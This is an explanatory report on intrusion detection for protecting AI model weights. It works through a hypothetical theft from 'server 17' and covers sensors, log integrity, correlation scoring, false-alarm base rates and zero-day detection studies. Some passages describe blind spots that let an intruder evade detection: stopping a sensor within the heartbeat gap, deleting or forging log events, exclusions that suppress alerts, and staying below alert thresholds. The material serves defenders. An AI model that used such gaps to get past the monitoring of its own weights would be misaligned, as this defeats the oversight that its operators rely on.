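If the host sensor on server 17 fails, staff see only a large upload to a new address, with nothing to link it to model weights. If the network sensor fails, they see only an odd file read that may look like a configuration mistake. Regular status messages can reveal that a sensor has stopped. A sensor that still runs but receives only part of the traffic is harder to find. It may count the packets it drops, but it cannot count those the switch never copied to it, so staff need to compare its totals with the switch's counters. Similarly, if weight storage logged a 60-gigabyte transfer to server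 17 but the host sensor there recorded no file read, the sensor needs checking.

### The event database

In the example, the event database receives two raw events, the file read and the connection. The connection record would typically include the time, addresses, ports, protocol and number of bytes. The profiles contain the files that the inference program has opened over a period such as the past 60 days, and the outside addresses that the cluster has contacted. No signature matches, because no known attack looks exactly like this.

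Most network sensors can also save whole packets, but NIST says they typically start saving them only after an alert, unless they have been keeping recent packets in temporary storage. For server 17, the saved traffic could therefore begin partway through the upload.

A rough calculation shows why companies don't save everything. Suppose the cluster has 1,000 machines, each producing 50 events a second, and each event is 500 bytes. The database then receives 25 million bytes a second, or 2.16 terabytes a day. The table compares this with full packets from a single link carrying 5 gigabits a second, and with 1,000 alerts a day of 2 kilobytes each.

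| Stored data | One day | 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw events from 1,000 machines | 2.16 terabytes | 194 terabytes |
| All packets on one link | 54 terabytes | 4,860 terabytes |
| Alerts | 2 megabytes | 180 megabytes |

The loads are assumptions, and compression would reduce the totals while backup copies would increase them. Still, a company can easily afford to keep alerts for years, whereas full packets become expensive within days. It is harder to decide how long to keep raw events. If an intruder took over server 17 four months before touching the weights, a database that deletes events after 90 days no longer has a record of the break-in. A company that wants to know how intruders got in has to keep events for longer than the dwell time it expects, which is the time between a break-in and its detection. It should also keep old versions of its rules so that investigators can tell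 whether the analysis module missed an event or had no rule for it at the time.

Accurate clocks are essential for putting events in order. Suppose the clock on server 17 is 60 seconds fast. The host sensor reports the file read at 02:15:07, and the network sensor, whose clock is right, reports the connection at 02:14:52. The events appear in the wrong order, so a rule for an unusual read followed by a new connection doesn't match. NIST advises synchronising all the clocks with the Network Time Protocol, which corrects computers' clocks over a network.

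IDMEF partly corrects for clocks that disagree. As Debar and colleagues explain, an alert can carry three times: when the analyser detected the event, when it created the alert, and the current time on its clock. The manager can compare the current time with its own clock and correct the other two times by the difference. Detection and creation times may be far apart, because an analyser may need minutes or hours of data to recognise a slow scan.

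An intruder who can delete events can hide the theft afterward. NIST recommends keeping logs both on the machine that produced them and in a central store, so the intruder has to alter two copies. The database can also chain the records by computing each record's hash from that record and the previous record's hash, so a change to record 500 breaks the chain from that point. Someone with full control of the database could recompute all the later hashes, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to a machine outside the database administrators' control. A hash chain can't detect false events sent by a compromised sensor.

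The database also needs protection from unauthorized readers. Wood and Erlinger require alerts to be encrypted in transit because the alerts can contain passwords and would greatly interest an intruder.

When the database fails, live alerts may continue for a while, since a sensor with its own rules can still detect a forbidden file read. But the analysis module loses the profiles that identify the address as new, and investigators lose the history that would show what else the program did that night. Ordinary causes include a full disk and a change in a vendor's log format that makes the database reject every record from one type of sensor. Staff can detect such failures by setting a minimum expected number of events per hour from each source. Wood and Erlinger suggest identifying each message by its sender's address and a sequence number. If the database holds messages 8,041 and 8,043 from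 one sender but not 8,042, then 8,042 got lost or somebody deleted it.

### The management station

Administrators use the management station to set what the sensors look for. For server 17, the administrator might write a rule that lets the inference program read only model A's files, and the station sends this rule to the host sensor. Before engineers move model B to the server, they have to change the rule, or the sensor will raise an alert on legitimate work. NIST found it generally impractical to link host products automatically to a company's records of planned changes, so administrators had to read the records and adjust the rules by hand. This would probably be very laborious for an AI company that changes models every week, and staff might be tempted to permit every model on every server, in which case the sensor would not raise an alert on the read of model B.

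New rules also come from vendors. NIST advises administrators to compare the checksum of a downloaded update with the vendor's, in case someone has altered the file, and to back up the current settings before installing it. They should try the update on a sensor reserved for testing first, because new signatures can set off large numbers of alerts. They may have to skip the test in an emergency, such as an active attack that only the new signature can detect.

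Administrators can turn off an alert that annoys them. In some products this stops only the message, and the sensor still examines the activity. In others it also turns off the related detection, which reduces the sensor's workload. Staff need to know which kind of product they have, because a later search for the suppressed findings will return nothing if detection was off.

The station must also check that the sensors work. Debar and colleagues use a "heartbeat" for this, a short message that an analyser sends at regular intervals, such as every ten minutes or every hour. If several in a row don't arrive, the analyser or its network connection has probably failed. Every manager that uses the format must accept heartbeats, but analysers don't have to send them.

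If the sensor on server 17 sends a heartbeat every ten minutes and the station warns staff after three are missing, an intruder who stops the sensor has 20 to 30 minutes before the warning, enough time to finish the 16-minute upload. Sending heartbeats every minute would shorten the gap to two or three minutes and add little traffic, but brief network faults would cause more warnings.

A heartbeat shows that a sensor is running, but not that it receives any traffic or would recognise an attack. A network sensor on a wrongly configured mirrored port can keep sending heartbeats on schedule while analysing nothing. A harmless test event is a better check. For example, a scheduled program could open a dummy weight file that no program is supposed to read, and staff could confirm that the alert appears on the screen. This tests the sensor, rule, analysis and display together. NIST recommends periodically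 checking that a system processes events and raises alerts properly, but warns that tests on live systems can disrupt them.

The components can communicate over a separate management network. Each sensor has one connection for the traffic it monitors and another for the management station, and it never passes traffic between them. According to NIST, this conceals the system from intruders, protects it from attack and leaves it enough bandwidth during a flood of hostile traffic. The drawbacks are the extra equipment and the inconvenience for staff, who need separate computers to use the system. A virtual network on the ordinary switches costs less, but a configuration mistake can expose it and heavy hostile traffic can saturate it. Host sensors usually have to rely on encryption over the ordinary network, because they run on machines already connected to it.

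Encryption alone doesn't establish who sent a message. Wood and Erlinger require the analyser and manager to authenticate each other, with a separate key for each sender. Without this, an intruder could send false alerts in a sensor's name, or pose as the manager and receive the real ones.

Everyone who uses the station should have a personal account with only the permissions they need. Analysts must be able to read alerts but may not need to change rules. Engineers who deploy models should preferably not be able to approve their own exceptions, because an insider who can both copy weights and edit the rule about copying them is unlikely to set off an alert.

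An intruder who takes over the management station can turn off sensors, change rules and read stored details of the company's weaknesses. Even if the station merely crashes, server 17's alert never reaches a person, and nobody learns if other sensors stop, though sensors may continue with their last set of rules. Analysts who see no alerts may assume there are no attacks. A second management server can take over after a crash and report that it has done so, and a separate messaging service can warn staff if the daily test alert fails to arrive. To catch unauthorised changes, the company can compare each sensor's rules with an approved copy kept elsewhere.

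### The analysis module

Some of the analysis runs on the sensor and some runs centrally. Central analysis often uses security information and event management (SIEM) software, which collects logs from many products. The software first normalises the logs, converting them into common fields. The host sensor identifies the server by name and records local time, while the network sensor records the server's address, 10.2.0.17, and universal time. The software has to match the name to the address and convert the times to a common zone. If a device on the route replaces internal addresses with a shared public one, as many firewalls do, the software also needs that device's record of which machine was using the public address at 02:14:52.

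NIST warns that SIEM products usually copy only some fields when they normalise logs, and that the conversion can lose or corrupt data. The products normally leave the original logs unchanged, so an analyst can check the converted data against them.

The module then compares the normalised events with its rules and profiles. The file read breaks the rule that allows only model A, and the destination is not on the cluster's 60-day list of addresses. Neither finding shows whether an attack is under way. NIST notes that host sensors often detect an event correctly but lack the context to determine whether it is malicious, because either an administrator or an intruder might replace the same file.

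The module then scores the findings so that staff know which to examine first. IDMEF records the possible impact separately from the analyser's confidence, which is useful because the theft of weights would be very serious even if the evidence for it is weak. Products can also take the target into account. In NIST's example, an attack on the Apache web server deserves a higher priority if the target runs Apache.

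A simple scheme might give the following points:

| Finding | Points |
| --- | --- |
| A program reads a weight file outside its permitted list | 40 |
| A server connects to an address new to the cluster | 30 |
| The server sends more than 10 gigabytes to that address | 20 |

Suppose an alert with 30 points waits in a queue until morning, while one with 80 wakes the analyst on call. None of these findings would wake the analyst by itself. Together they total 90 points, but the module can add them up only if it identifies them as related.

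The correlation module links these findings. For each machine, it keeps a list of recent findings and deletes those older than a fixed period, here ten minutes. When a new finding arrives, the module searches for others with the same machine, account or address. At 02:14:52 the list for server 17 contains the file read, so the new connection raises the total to 70. At 500 megabits a second, the server has sent 10 gigabytes by 02:17:32, 160 seconds later, which raises the total to 90. The module then alerts the analyst, with 13 minutes and 20 seconds of the upload left.

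This assumes that the network sensor reports a connection's size while the connection is still open. Some sensors write the record only when the connection closes, which would delay the last 20 points until 02:30:52, when the whole file has gone. Sending log data in batches also causes delays. NIST says the data may reach a SIEM product only every five or ten minutes, so an alert often appears first on the detection system's own screen.

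In IDMEF, the result is a correlation alert, which gives a reason for grouping several earlier alerts and lists their identifiers. The original alerts stay in the database, so the analyst can check each one. Wood and Erlinger also suggest that an alert include the identifier of the raw event behind it. The analyst can then trace the score of 90 back to the record of the file read.

The choice of period is a compromise. If the program waited an hour between reading the file and connecting to the address, a ten-minute list would no longer contain the read. A week-long list would still contain it, but would also join many unrelated events and produce more false alerts. Adding up points also treats the findings as separate pieces of evidence, even when they share a cause. If an engineer really is copying model B to a new supplier, that explains all three findings, and the score of 90 is far too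 high.

The last step is escalation, which gets the alert to someone who can act. NIST says notifications usually contain only basic information, so the analyst has to open the console for details. Some consoles can turn the alert into a case, record what each person finds and pass it to other staff. The company also needs a rule for unanswered alerts. For instance, the system could call a second analyst if the first doesn't respond within three minutes.

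If the analyst takes ten minutes to log in and check whether anybody planned to move model B, nearly 80% of the file will have been uploaded by 02:27:32. This is a good case for an automatic response, because cutting off one new address would not affect customers, who reach the server through the gateway, and the copy can be restarted if the engineer's story is true. Wood and Erlinger require alerts to state any automatic action, so that the analyst knows whether the upload is still running.

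If the analysis module stops, the sensors and the database may appear healthy while events about server 17 pile up unread. Staff can notice this from a growing delay between an event's arrival and its analysis, or from a missing test alert. A missing rule is much harder to notice, because the module is still working. When a new rule becomes available, staff can run it over stored events to see what it would have caught. They might discover the read of model B weeks later, if the database still holds the record.

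## False alarms and the base rate, 2000–2026

An analyst who gets an alert needs to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on how accurate the detection system is and how rare intrusions are. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson argued that because intrusions are so rare, a detection system's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

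### Axelsson's calculation

The calculation needs three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of all events that belong to an intrusion. The detection rate, d, is the share of those events that trigger an alert. The false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert.

Out of N events, bN are hostile, and d × bN of them trigger alerts. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and f × (1 − b)N of them trigger alerts too. To find the probability that an alert is real, divide the true alerts by all the alerts. N cancels out, which leaves a form of Bayes' theorem:

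P(intrusion | alert) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When the base rate b is tiny, 1 − b is almost 1, so a system with detection rate d and false positive rate f produces about bd/f true alerts for every false one. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate has to be roughly as small as the base rate.

Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, a million audit records a day, and two intrusions a day that affect ten records each. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million. If the system detects all 20 and flags only one harmless record in 100,000, it produces 20 true alerts and 10 false ones, so two-thirds of the alerts are real. With a detection rate of 70%, it produces 14 true alerts and 10 false ones, so 58% are real. If the system flags one harmless record in 1,000, only 2% of alerts are real, even with perfect detection.

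The base-rate fallacy is concluding that a system's alerts are almost certainly right because it wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson compared published test results with the false positive rate he considered necessary and found that the worse detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high. The best signature detector in a US military evaluation came close to meeting his requirement, but the evaluation used simulated traffic.

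He acknowledged that his inputs were guesses, because hardly anyone published figures on real intrusions. He also guessed that a security officer would tolerate half of all alarms being false. He thought this generous, since studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships suggested that most would have stopped trusting the alarm by that point.

### Fifty million events a day

In a larger hypothetical case, an AI cluster of 1,000 machines sends 50 million events a day to its analysis module, and 100 of those events are hostile. The system detects 90% of the hostile events and flags one harmless event in 10,000. It therefore raises 90 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones each day, so under 2% of its alerts are true.

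If the system caught all 100 hostile events, the share of alerts that were real would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. If it instead flagged only one in a million harmless events, it would raise 50 false alerts, and 64% of all alerts would be real.

Reviewing all 5,090 alerts at five minutes each would take 53 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A company with ten analysts can review 960. If they pick alerts at random, they will reach about 17 of the 90 true ones, so they will review only about 17% of hostile events, although the system detects 90%.

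### Requiring two sensors to agree

Suppose the cluster has a host sensor and a network sensor, each with the rates above, and the module raises an alert only when both flag the same event. If their errors are independent, the probabilities multiply. Both sensors flag the same harmless event one time in 100 million, which produces one false alert every two days. Both flag the same hostile event with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which produces 81 true alerts a day. More than 99% of alerts are therefore real.

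Independence is a strong assumption. As with the points added up for server 17, one harmless copy of a model's weights can set off both sensors. What matters is how often the network sensor repeats the host sensor's mistakes:

| Host sensor's false alerts that the network sensor repeats | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% (independent errors) | 0.5 | 99% |
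| 1% | 50 | 62% |
| 10% | 500 | 14% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 3% |

Every row of the table has 81 true alerts, on the assumption that the sensors still detect attacks independently. Even a modest overlap in their errors removes most of the gain.

Requiring both sensors to agree also reduces detections. The system now misses 19 hostile events a day instead of 10, and it can miss many more if some attacks are visible to only one sensor. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, matched network alerts with 11 successful attacks on a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Users or other tools, rather than network alerts, revealed four of the attacks. A rule that required the network monitor to agree would have suppressed any correct host alert about those four. Alerting when either sensor flags an event would catch 99 of the 100 hostile events in the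 invented cluster but double the false alerts to about 10,000.

A less drastic option is to use agreement to rank alerts instead of discarding them. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight sets of alerts in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* They used scores that rise when, for example, several different rules trigger on one machine within an hour. Their measure was the probability that a randomly chosen true alert scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for a random order. The combined score averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by the severity each rule's author assigned.

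In the set with the lowest share of true alerts, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real. The top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of them, while sorting by severity would have put about 29 there. An analyst who reads the top tenth would still read about 876 false alerts to find the 43 true ones. Seven of the eight sets came from test networks with simulated users, and the attack on the one real company was also simulated. The share of true alerts ranged from 1% to 98% across the sets, far higher than most security teams can expect.

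Roelofs (2024) reports that at a company with more than 50,000 employees, a model that combined weak alert signals found all 592 attacks with 2 false positives. Because such a model works from alerts, it cannot detect an attack that no sensor flagged.

### What a real alert queue contains

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that reviews an organisation's alerts. The one that Yang and colleagues studied has nine members and protects thousands of servers with more than 17,000 users. Its network monitor, Zeek, produced 115.6 million alerts in the periods they examined. The average was about 135,000 a day up to August 2020 and 25,000 a day from December 2020, when the rules were better. They sorted the alerts from the later period by cause:

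| Cause | Alerts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Automatic blocking handled 45% of these, leaving nearly 14,000 a day. If all nine people had worked every day, each would have had about 1,500 to read.

A benign trigger is an alert whose rule matched correctly on activity that had a legitimate reason. Outside firms hired to test the centre's security caused 2.7 million benign triggers, and another 2.6 million were notices about logging failures. The categories are imperfect, since the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a member of the SOC had set up without documenting it.

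In these figures, the base rate depends heavily on what counts as an intrusion. At least 27% of the alerts were real under NIST's 2001 definition, which includes failed attempts, but only one in 13,000 was real if only successful attacks count. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day, which is far too low for a centre whose monitor produced about 6,800 alerts a day on failed attacks. His conclusion still holds, because the staff mainly need to find successful attacks, and those are still very rare.

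Data from companies is scarcer. Uetz and colleagues collected alerts from 44 servers at a business-software provider for a week. Six rules in one of the company's detection products produced 15,060 alerts, about 13,000 of which were unrelated to the simulated attack.

### What analysts call a false positive

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) takes the figure in its title from one lead analyst's estimate: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." The researchers interviewed 21 practitioners at seven SOCs and surveyed 20, of whom 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed.

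The interviews showed that analysts use the term "false positive" in different ways. One SOC had a customer that sold drop tables, a kind of furniture, and every sale triggered an alert for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command. Everyone would call that a false positive. Another common alert correctly reports an outdated version of Java on a machine where the company has decided to keep it. Some analysts call this a false positive too, but others call it a benign trigger because the tool worked correctly. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most of the alerts behind the 99% figure were benign triggers.

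This may explain a disagreement between two studies. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed SOC staff who complained about the volume of alerts but did not consider false positives a major problem. If the staff counted only the tools' mistakes as false positives, the two studies are compatible.

In Axelsson's formula, both kinds of alert add to the false positive rate, but they need different remedies. A better-written rule could distinguish furniture from a database command. Better matching won't remove the Java alert, because the match is already correct. The system needs a record of what the company has permitted, and often nobody has made one. One interviewee's team investigated a flood of unfamiliar network traffic that came from a new security tool. The networking team, who sat next to them, hadn't known about the tool either.

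### When a correct alert gets no response

Before its 2013 data breach, the US retailer Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the detector correctly raised an alert, which the company's security operations center in Bangalore passed to the one in Minneapolis, but Minneapolis took no action. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that function off.

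A break-in at the supercomputing centre in November 2021 is better documented. During the month before, the attacker scanned the network on five separate days and set off five alerts, which attracted no attention. At 03:42 on 10 November the attacker got in through a database account with no password, which triggered no alert. Two minutes later the compromised server began scanning other machines and alerts started to arrive. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 07:11, almost three and a half hours after the first of these alerts. Across 20 years of incident reports, Yang and colleagues found that attacks began more often outside working hours, but most were discovered during them.

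Fatigue could plausibly cause such delays, but so could understaffing at night. Experiments can separate the two. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes earlier work by Dutt and colleagues, who trained two groups of people on simulated alerts. Real threats made up 52% of the training alerts for one group and 12% for the other. Both groups then judged a new set of alerts, of which 32% were real threats. The group trained on rarer threats missed more threats and flagged more harmless events as threats. Rare threats therefore seem to make people less accurate as well as busier, though even 12% is far above the share in a real queue.

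*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, still lists Axelsson's constraint among the main causes of alert fatigue. It proposes tracking an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. A company that measures only its sensors would miss this number, which matters because an alert about a real attack is of little use if nobody reads it.

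Analysts can judge an alert correctly without being able to explain what caused it. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases drawn from its own alerts. The analysts correctly judged whether an alert was real 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain well. This was a small study of one team, but the gap matters because analysts use their explanations to decide how to prevent the next false alert.

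### The price of silencing rules

The usual remedy for a rule that raises too many false alarms is an exclusion, which prevents alerts in particular circumstances. For example, upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus kept triggering a rule about deleted scheduled tasks, so a maintainer added an exclusion for the kind of account that performed the upgrades. This was reasonable, but an exclusion can also suppress alerts about an intruder whose activity fits it.

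*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to Sigma, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The paper estimates that 87% of exclusions are still in force three years after they are added. Exclusions last just as long when the rule is the only one in the collection for a particular attack technique, which suggests that nobody prioritizes reviews by how much damage an exclusion could do. A company may edit its own copy of the rules, so its exclusions could last for more or less time.

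Each exclusion lowers the false alarm rate (f) immediately, and staff notice that they have fewer alerts to review, but any drop in the detection rate (d) stays hidden until an attack falls within the exclusion.

Better rules can avoid some needless work. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) finds that network rules create much more of it if they don't limit repeated alerts or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Rules that look for a general characteristic to try to catch more variants also add work. The paper reports that a SOC applied the paper's design principles and reduced its workload without losing coverage.

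However, limiting repeated alerts can lose evidence. At the supercomputing centre, Zeek combined many scanning alerts into summaries that left out the list of targets. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of the alerts until they searched the much larger connection logs, which the centre keeps for two years.

### Counting incidents instead of events

One reply to Axelsson is that analysts investigate incidents, not single events. An intrusion usually produces many events, and the system doesn't have to detect them all. If it classifies whole machines or whole days of activity, the base rate should be higher.

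Axelsson's article describes an imaginary site with 100,000 events a day, each made up of ten records, and two intrusions that affect one event each. The base rate is 2 in 100,000 whether one counts events or records, because grouping records into events reduces the hostile and harmless totals by the same factor. Counting incidents raises the base rate only if harmless activity falls into larger groups than hostile activity does.

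Grouping events by machine raises the base rate in the invented cluster, but nearly all the flagged machines are still false alarms. Suppose the 100 hostile events belong to two intrusions, each confined to a different machine. Then 2 machines in 1,000 are compromised each day, compared with 1 hostile event in 500,000. But each machine produces 50,000 events a day, and so about five false alerts. If a single alert puts a machine on the analysts' list, the list will include more than 99% of the healthy machines, and only about 0.2% of the machines on it will be compromised.

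A threshold works far better, even with the same sensors. If the system reports only machines with at least 15 alerts in a day, both compromised machines are almost certain to appear, since each has about 50. If false alerts occur independently at random, a healthy machine reaches 15 about once in 4,400 days, which adds one healthy machine to the list every four or five days. About 90% of the machines on the list are then compromised.

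So the reply is right in principle, but false alerts do not occur at random. They come in bursts from backups, scans and software updates. If 100 of the machines run a harmless daily job that sets off 15 or more alerts, the list has 102 machines and the real share is back to 2%. The threshold also delays the report until the fifteenth alert, and an intruder who causes only five hostile events on a machine will usually stay below it. (The article *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle way between acting on every signal and ignoring them all.)

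A rough check using the supercomputing centre's data suggests that true alerts group more heavily than false ones. Of the 1,114 alerts tied to successful attacks from December 2020 onwards, 1,101 came from the database break-in and 13 from two further attacks, making three incidents in all. The full 14.4 million alerts involved about 1.9 million different network addresses. Treating each address as one case gives three real cases among 1.9 million, or about one in 620,000, compared with one alert in 13,000 before grouping. This crude grouping therefore lowers the base rate to about a fiftieth of its earlier value.

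A better grouping could do the reverse, for instance by merging all of one testing firm's scans into a single case. That requires knowing which addresses belong to the firm. Yang and colleagues needed two of the centre's analysts and a lot of manual checking to identify them.

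## Detecting attacks never seen before, 1998–2026

A detection system that catches 90% of known attacks may catch a much smaller share of attacks nobody has seen before. An overall detection rate hides this difference, so a fair test has to count new attacks separately, as some researchers have done since 1998.

### What an old signature can still catch

Writing a signature requires a recording of the attack or a description of the flaw it exploits, and defenders have neither for a zero-day. Snort's rule for phf, for example, is no help against an unknown flaw in another program. Even after a flaw becomes public, somebody has to write a rule, test it and send it to the sensors, and the software's maker has often released a patch by then.

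However, an intrusion usually takes several steps, and only one of them has to be new. Suppose an intruder uses an unknown flaw to take over a data-processing worker in an AI cluster. The file that exploits the flaw matches no signature. The intruder then downloads a remote-control program that other intruders have used for years, and it contacts its operator in its usual format. A signature for the program or its messages can trigger an alert, but the alert won't identify the flaw.

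Some new exploits also share features with known attacks. They may request a file or command that rule writers already treat as sensitive, or contain the same filler instructions as older exploits. A rule that describes the general flaw is more likely to match a new attack than one that describes a single attack program.

In *Re: Zero day attack protection*, a message to Snort's mailing list, Esler (2013) says that existing Snort rules "quite often" cover newly found vulnerabilities. Esler worked for Sourcefire, the company behind Snort. When its researchers found that an old rule already covered a new vulnerability, they added a reference to that rule. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it gives no count.

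*Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks* (Holm, 2014) tested Snort, using an old official rule set, against 356 severe attacks. Of these, 183 were zero-days for that rule set, because the people who wrote it could not have known about them. The rules should in theory have covered the other 173.

| Attacks | Number | Share detected | Approximate number detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
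| New to the rule set | 183 | 17% | 31 |
| Known to the rule set | 173 | 54% | 93 |

Holm then examined how Snort had caught the new attacks, how prone the rules were to false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them. This led to a more conservative estimate of 8.2%, or about 15 of the 183.

So signatures can detect some zero-days, but a company that relied on them would miss most. The 54% is almost as worrying, because it means Snort missed nearly half of the attacks its rules should have covered. Holm tested only one product with one old rule set. A current set might do better on known attacks, but not necessarily on new ones.

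### How long zero-days went unnoticed

It is hard to measure how long an attack continues before anyone can write a signature for it, because people rarely keep records of attacks they haven't noticed. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for past attacks in records from Symantec, the security company where they worked. Its software recorded the programs that consenting customers downloaded, whether or not the programs seemed dangerous. The records covered about 300 million files on 11 million computers, starting in February 2008.

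Bilge and Dumitras began with publicly disclosed flaws in Windows and Windows software, and looked up the malicious programs that exploited each one. They took the hashes of those programs' files from antivirus reports and searched the old download records for them. If a file had reached a customer's computer before the flaw became public, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for 19 days to 30 months before disclosure. The paper gives an average of 312 days and a median of eight months, but the dates it lists give an average of 360 days and a median of nine months. In the longest case, a file exploiting a flaw in Windows shortcuts reached a customer in February 2008. The flaw became public only in July 2010, after the Stuxnet worm had used it against industrial control systems.

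The true durations may be longer, because that file appears in the first month of the records and may have been in circulation before then. The method could not find attacks on websites, and it often failed when the malicious file changed from copy to copy. It missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had reported.

These figures measure the time until the flaw became public, not dwell time. A victim might have noticed strange traffic and removed the intruder months earlier without learning which flaw they had used. The study therefore shows how long defenders lacked a signature written for the flaw, but not how well anomaly detection would have worked in the meantime.

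Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Afterwards, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. A signature written on the day of disclosure can therefore still protect most of the eventual targets. It comes too late for the few targets that the first attackers chose, and a company with valuable model weights is more likely than most to be one of those targets.

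### The DARPA evaluations of 1998 and 1999

In the late 1990s, DARPA was funding several new detection systems and paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare them. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the first test, in 1998. The laboratory wanted data that any researcher could use, but it could not attack a working network, and removing all the private information from real traffic would have meant checking every e-mail and file. It therefore built an imitation of the network at a small US Air Force base.

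Software simulated hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers who sent mail, browsed copies of real websites and logged in to other machines. A few computers imitated thousands. Six research groups received seven weeks of training data with the attacks labelled, then two weeks of unlabelled test data. They returned lists of suspected attacks, usually with a score for each.

To compare the systems, the laboratory set a high threshold for these scores and lowered it step by step, each time counting the attacks detected and the false alarms per day. The results form a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how many more false alarms come with each gain in detection.

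The test had four categories of attack. Probes search for weak points, and denial-of-service attacks disrupt a machine or service. Remote-to-local attacks give an outsider access to a machine, and user-to-root attacks give an ordinary user an administrator's powers. "Old" attacks appeared in the training data, while "new" ones appeared only in the test.

The best overall system detected about 75% of the 120 test attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day. At 10 false alarms a day, the top two systems in each category detected between 63% and 93% of old attacks, but fewer than 25% of new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks.

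New probes and user-to-root attacks resembled old ones, so they were not significantly harder to detect. The new probes still contacted many machines or ports in a short time. The new user-to-root attacks exploited different flaws, but many still opened a command shell with administrator privileges, which left the same traces. By contrast, the three leading systems all labelled one new denial-of-service attack as normal, even though it sent about 10,000 identical e-mails to one user within seconds and anyone reading the mail log would have noticed it.

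In *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report on a second test that put more emphasis on new attacks. Two of its three training weeks contained no attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn what was normal. The targets now included a Windows NT machine.

| | 1998 | 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research groups | 6 | 8 |
| Types of attack | 38 | 58 |
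| Old attacks detected | 63% to 93%, depending on category | 72% on average |
| New attacks detected | Under 25% in two categories, similar to old attacks in the other two | 19% on average |

The 1999 figures are for the best system in each category at 10 false alarms a day. The 19% is rough because the comparison included only 45 new attacks, but the small sample is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The scoring was also generous, since it ignored any attack that a system's designers had said it wasn't meant to detect.

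No system detected any instance of 10 of the 58 attack types. Four of these were new, four were disguised versions of older attacks, and two were undisguised older attacks. Sometimes the system had no matching rule. In other cases it did not monitor the protocol the attack used, or did not analyse it in enough depth. Sometimes the targeted machine kept no audit log. A better learning method would not have detected an attack the sensors never recorded.

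But the sensors had often recorded the evidence. A later analysis showed that specific signatures for the machine's logs could have detected all but two of the Windows NT attacks with few false alarms. The groups had too little experience with Windows NT to write them.

One anomaly detector used a neural network to learn the normal order of system calls, an idea close to that of Forrest and colleagues. It needed no description of any attack. On the machine with the most detailed audit logs, it found all 22 user-to-root attacks in 1998, with slightly more than 10 false alarms a day, and all 11 in 1999. However, it covered only that category of attack, on one operating system.

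### Doubts about the test traffic

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh, a security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised Lincoln Laboratory's evaluations. He objected mainly that the laboratory had not shown that its imitation traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that affect false alarms. Real networks carry many malformed packets from faulty but harmless software, and these can set off false alarms. If the imitation traffic contained fewer of them, the systems would have produced fewer false alarms in the test than on a real network.

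McHugh also questioned the mix of attacks, which did not reflect how often real attackers used each type, and the decision to classify attacks by what the attacker gained. A detector responds to the traces an attack leaves, so its designers would have learned more about what to improve from results grouped by those traces.

He also pointed out that the meaning of "false alarms per day" depends on the amount of traffic. The 1999 network carried about 411 megabytes a day between the base and the simulated internet, an average of only 38 kilobits a second. In 1998 there were about 66,000 normal sessions a day, so 10 false alarms a day meant one for every 6,600 sessions. At one false alarm for every 6,600 events, an AI cluster with 50 million events a day would have about 7,600 false alarms a day.

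Lippmann and colleagues partly agree. They attribute the low false alarm rates of 1999 to light, steady traffic and to the three weeks the groups had to tune their systems.

Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found a more specific fault in 2003. Every internet packet carries a counter, called "time to live", that each router reduces by one. In the 1999 data, the values 126 and 253 occurred only in hostile packets, while normal packets usually had 127 or 254. The difference was probably an accident of the machines used to send the attacks. A learning program could score well by memorising those two numbers but would then be useless on any other network.

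McHugh's criticism weakens the false alarm figures more than it does the comparison between old and new attacks. Both kinds of attack ran against the same background traffic, so an unrealistic background cannot easily explain why the systems detected 72% of the old attacks and 19% of the new ones.

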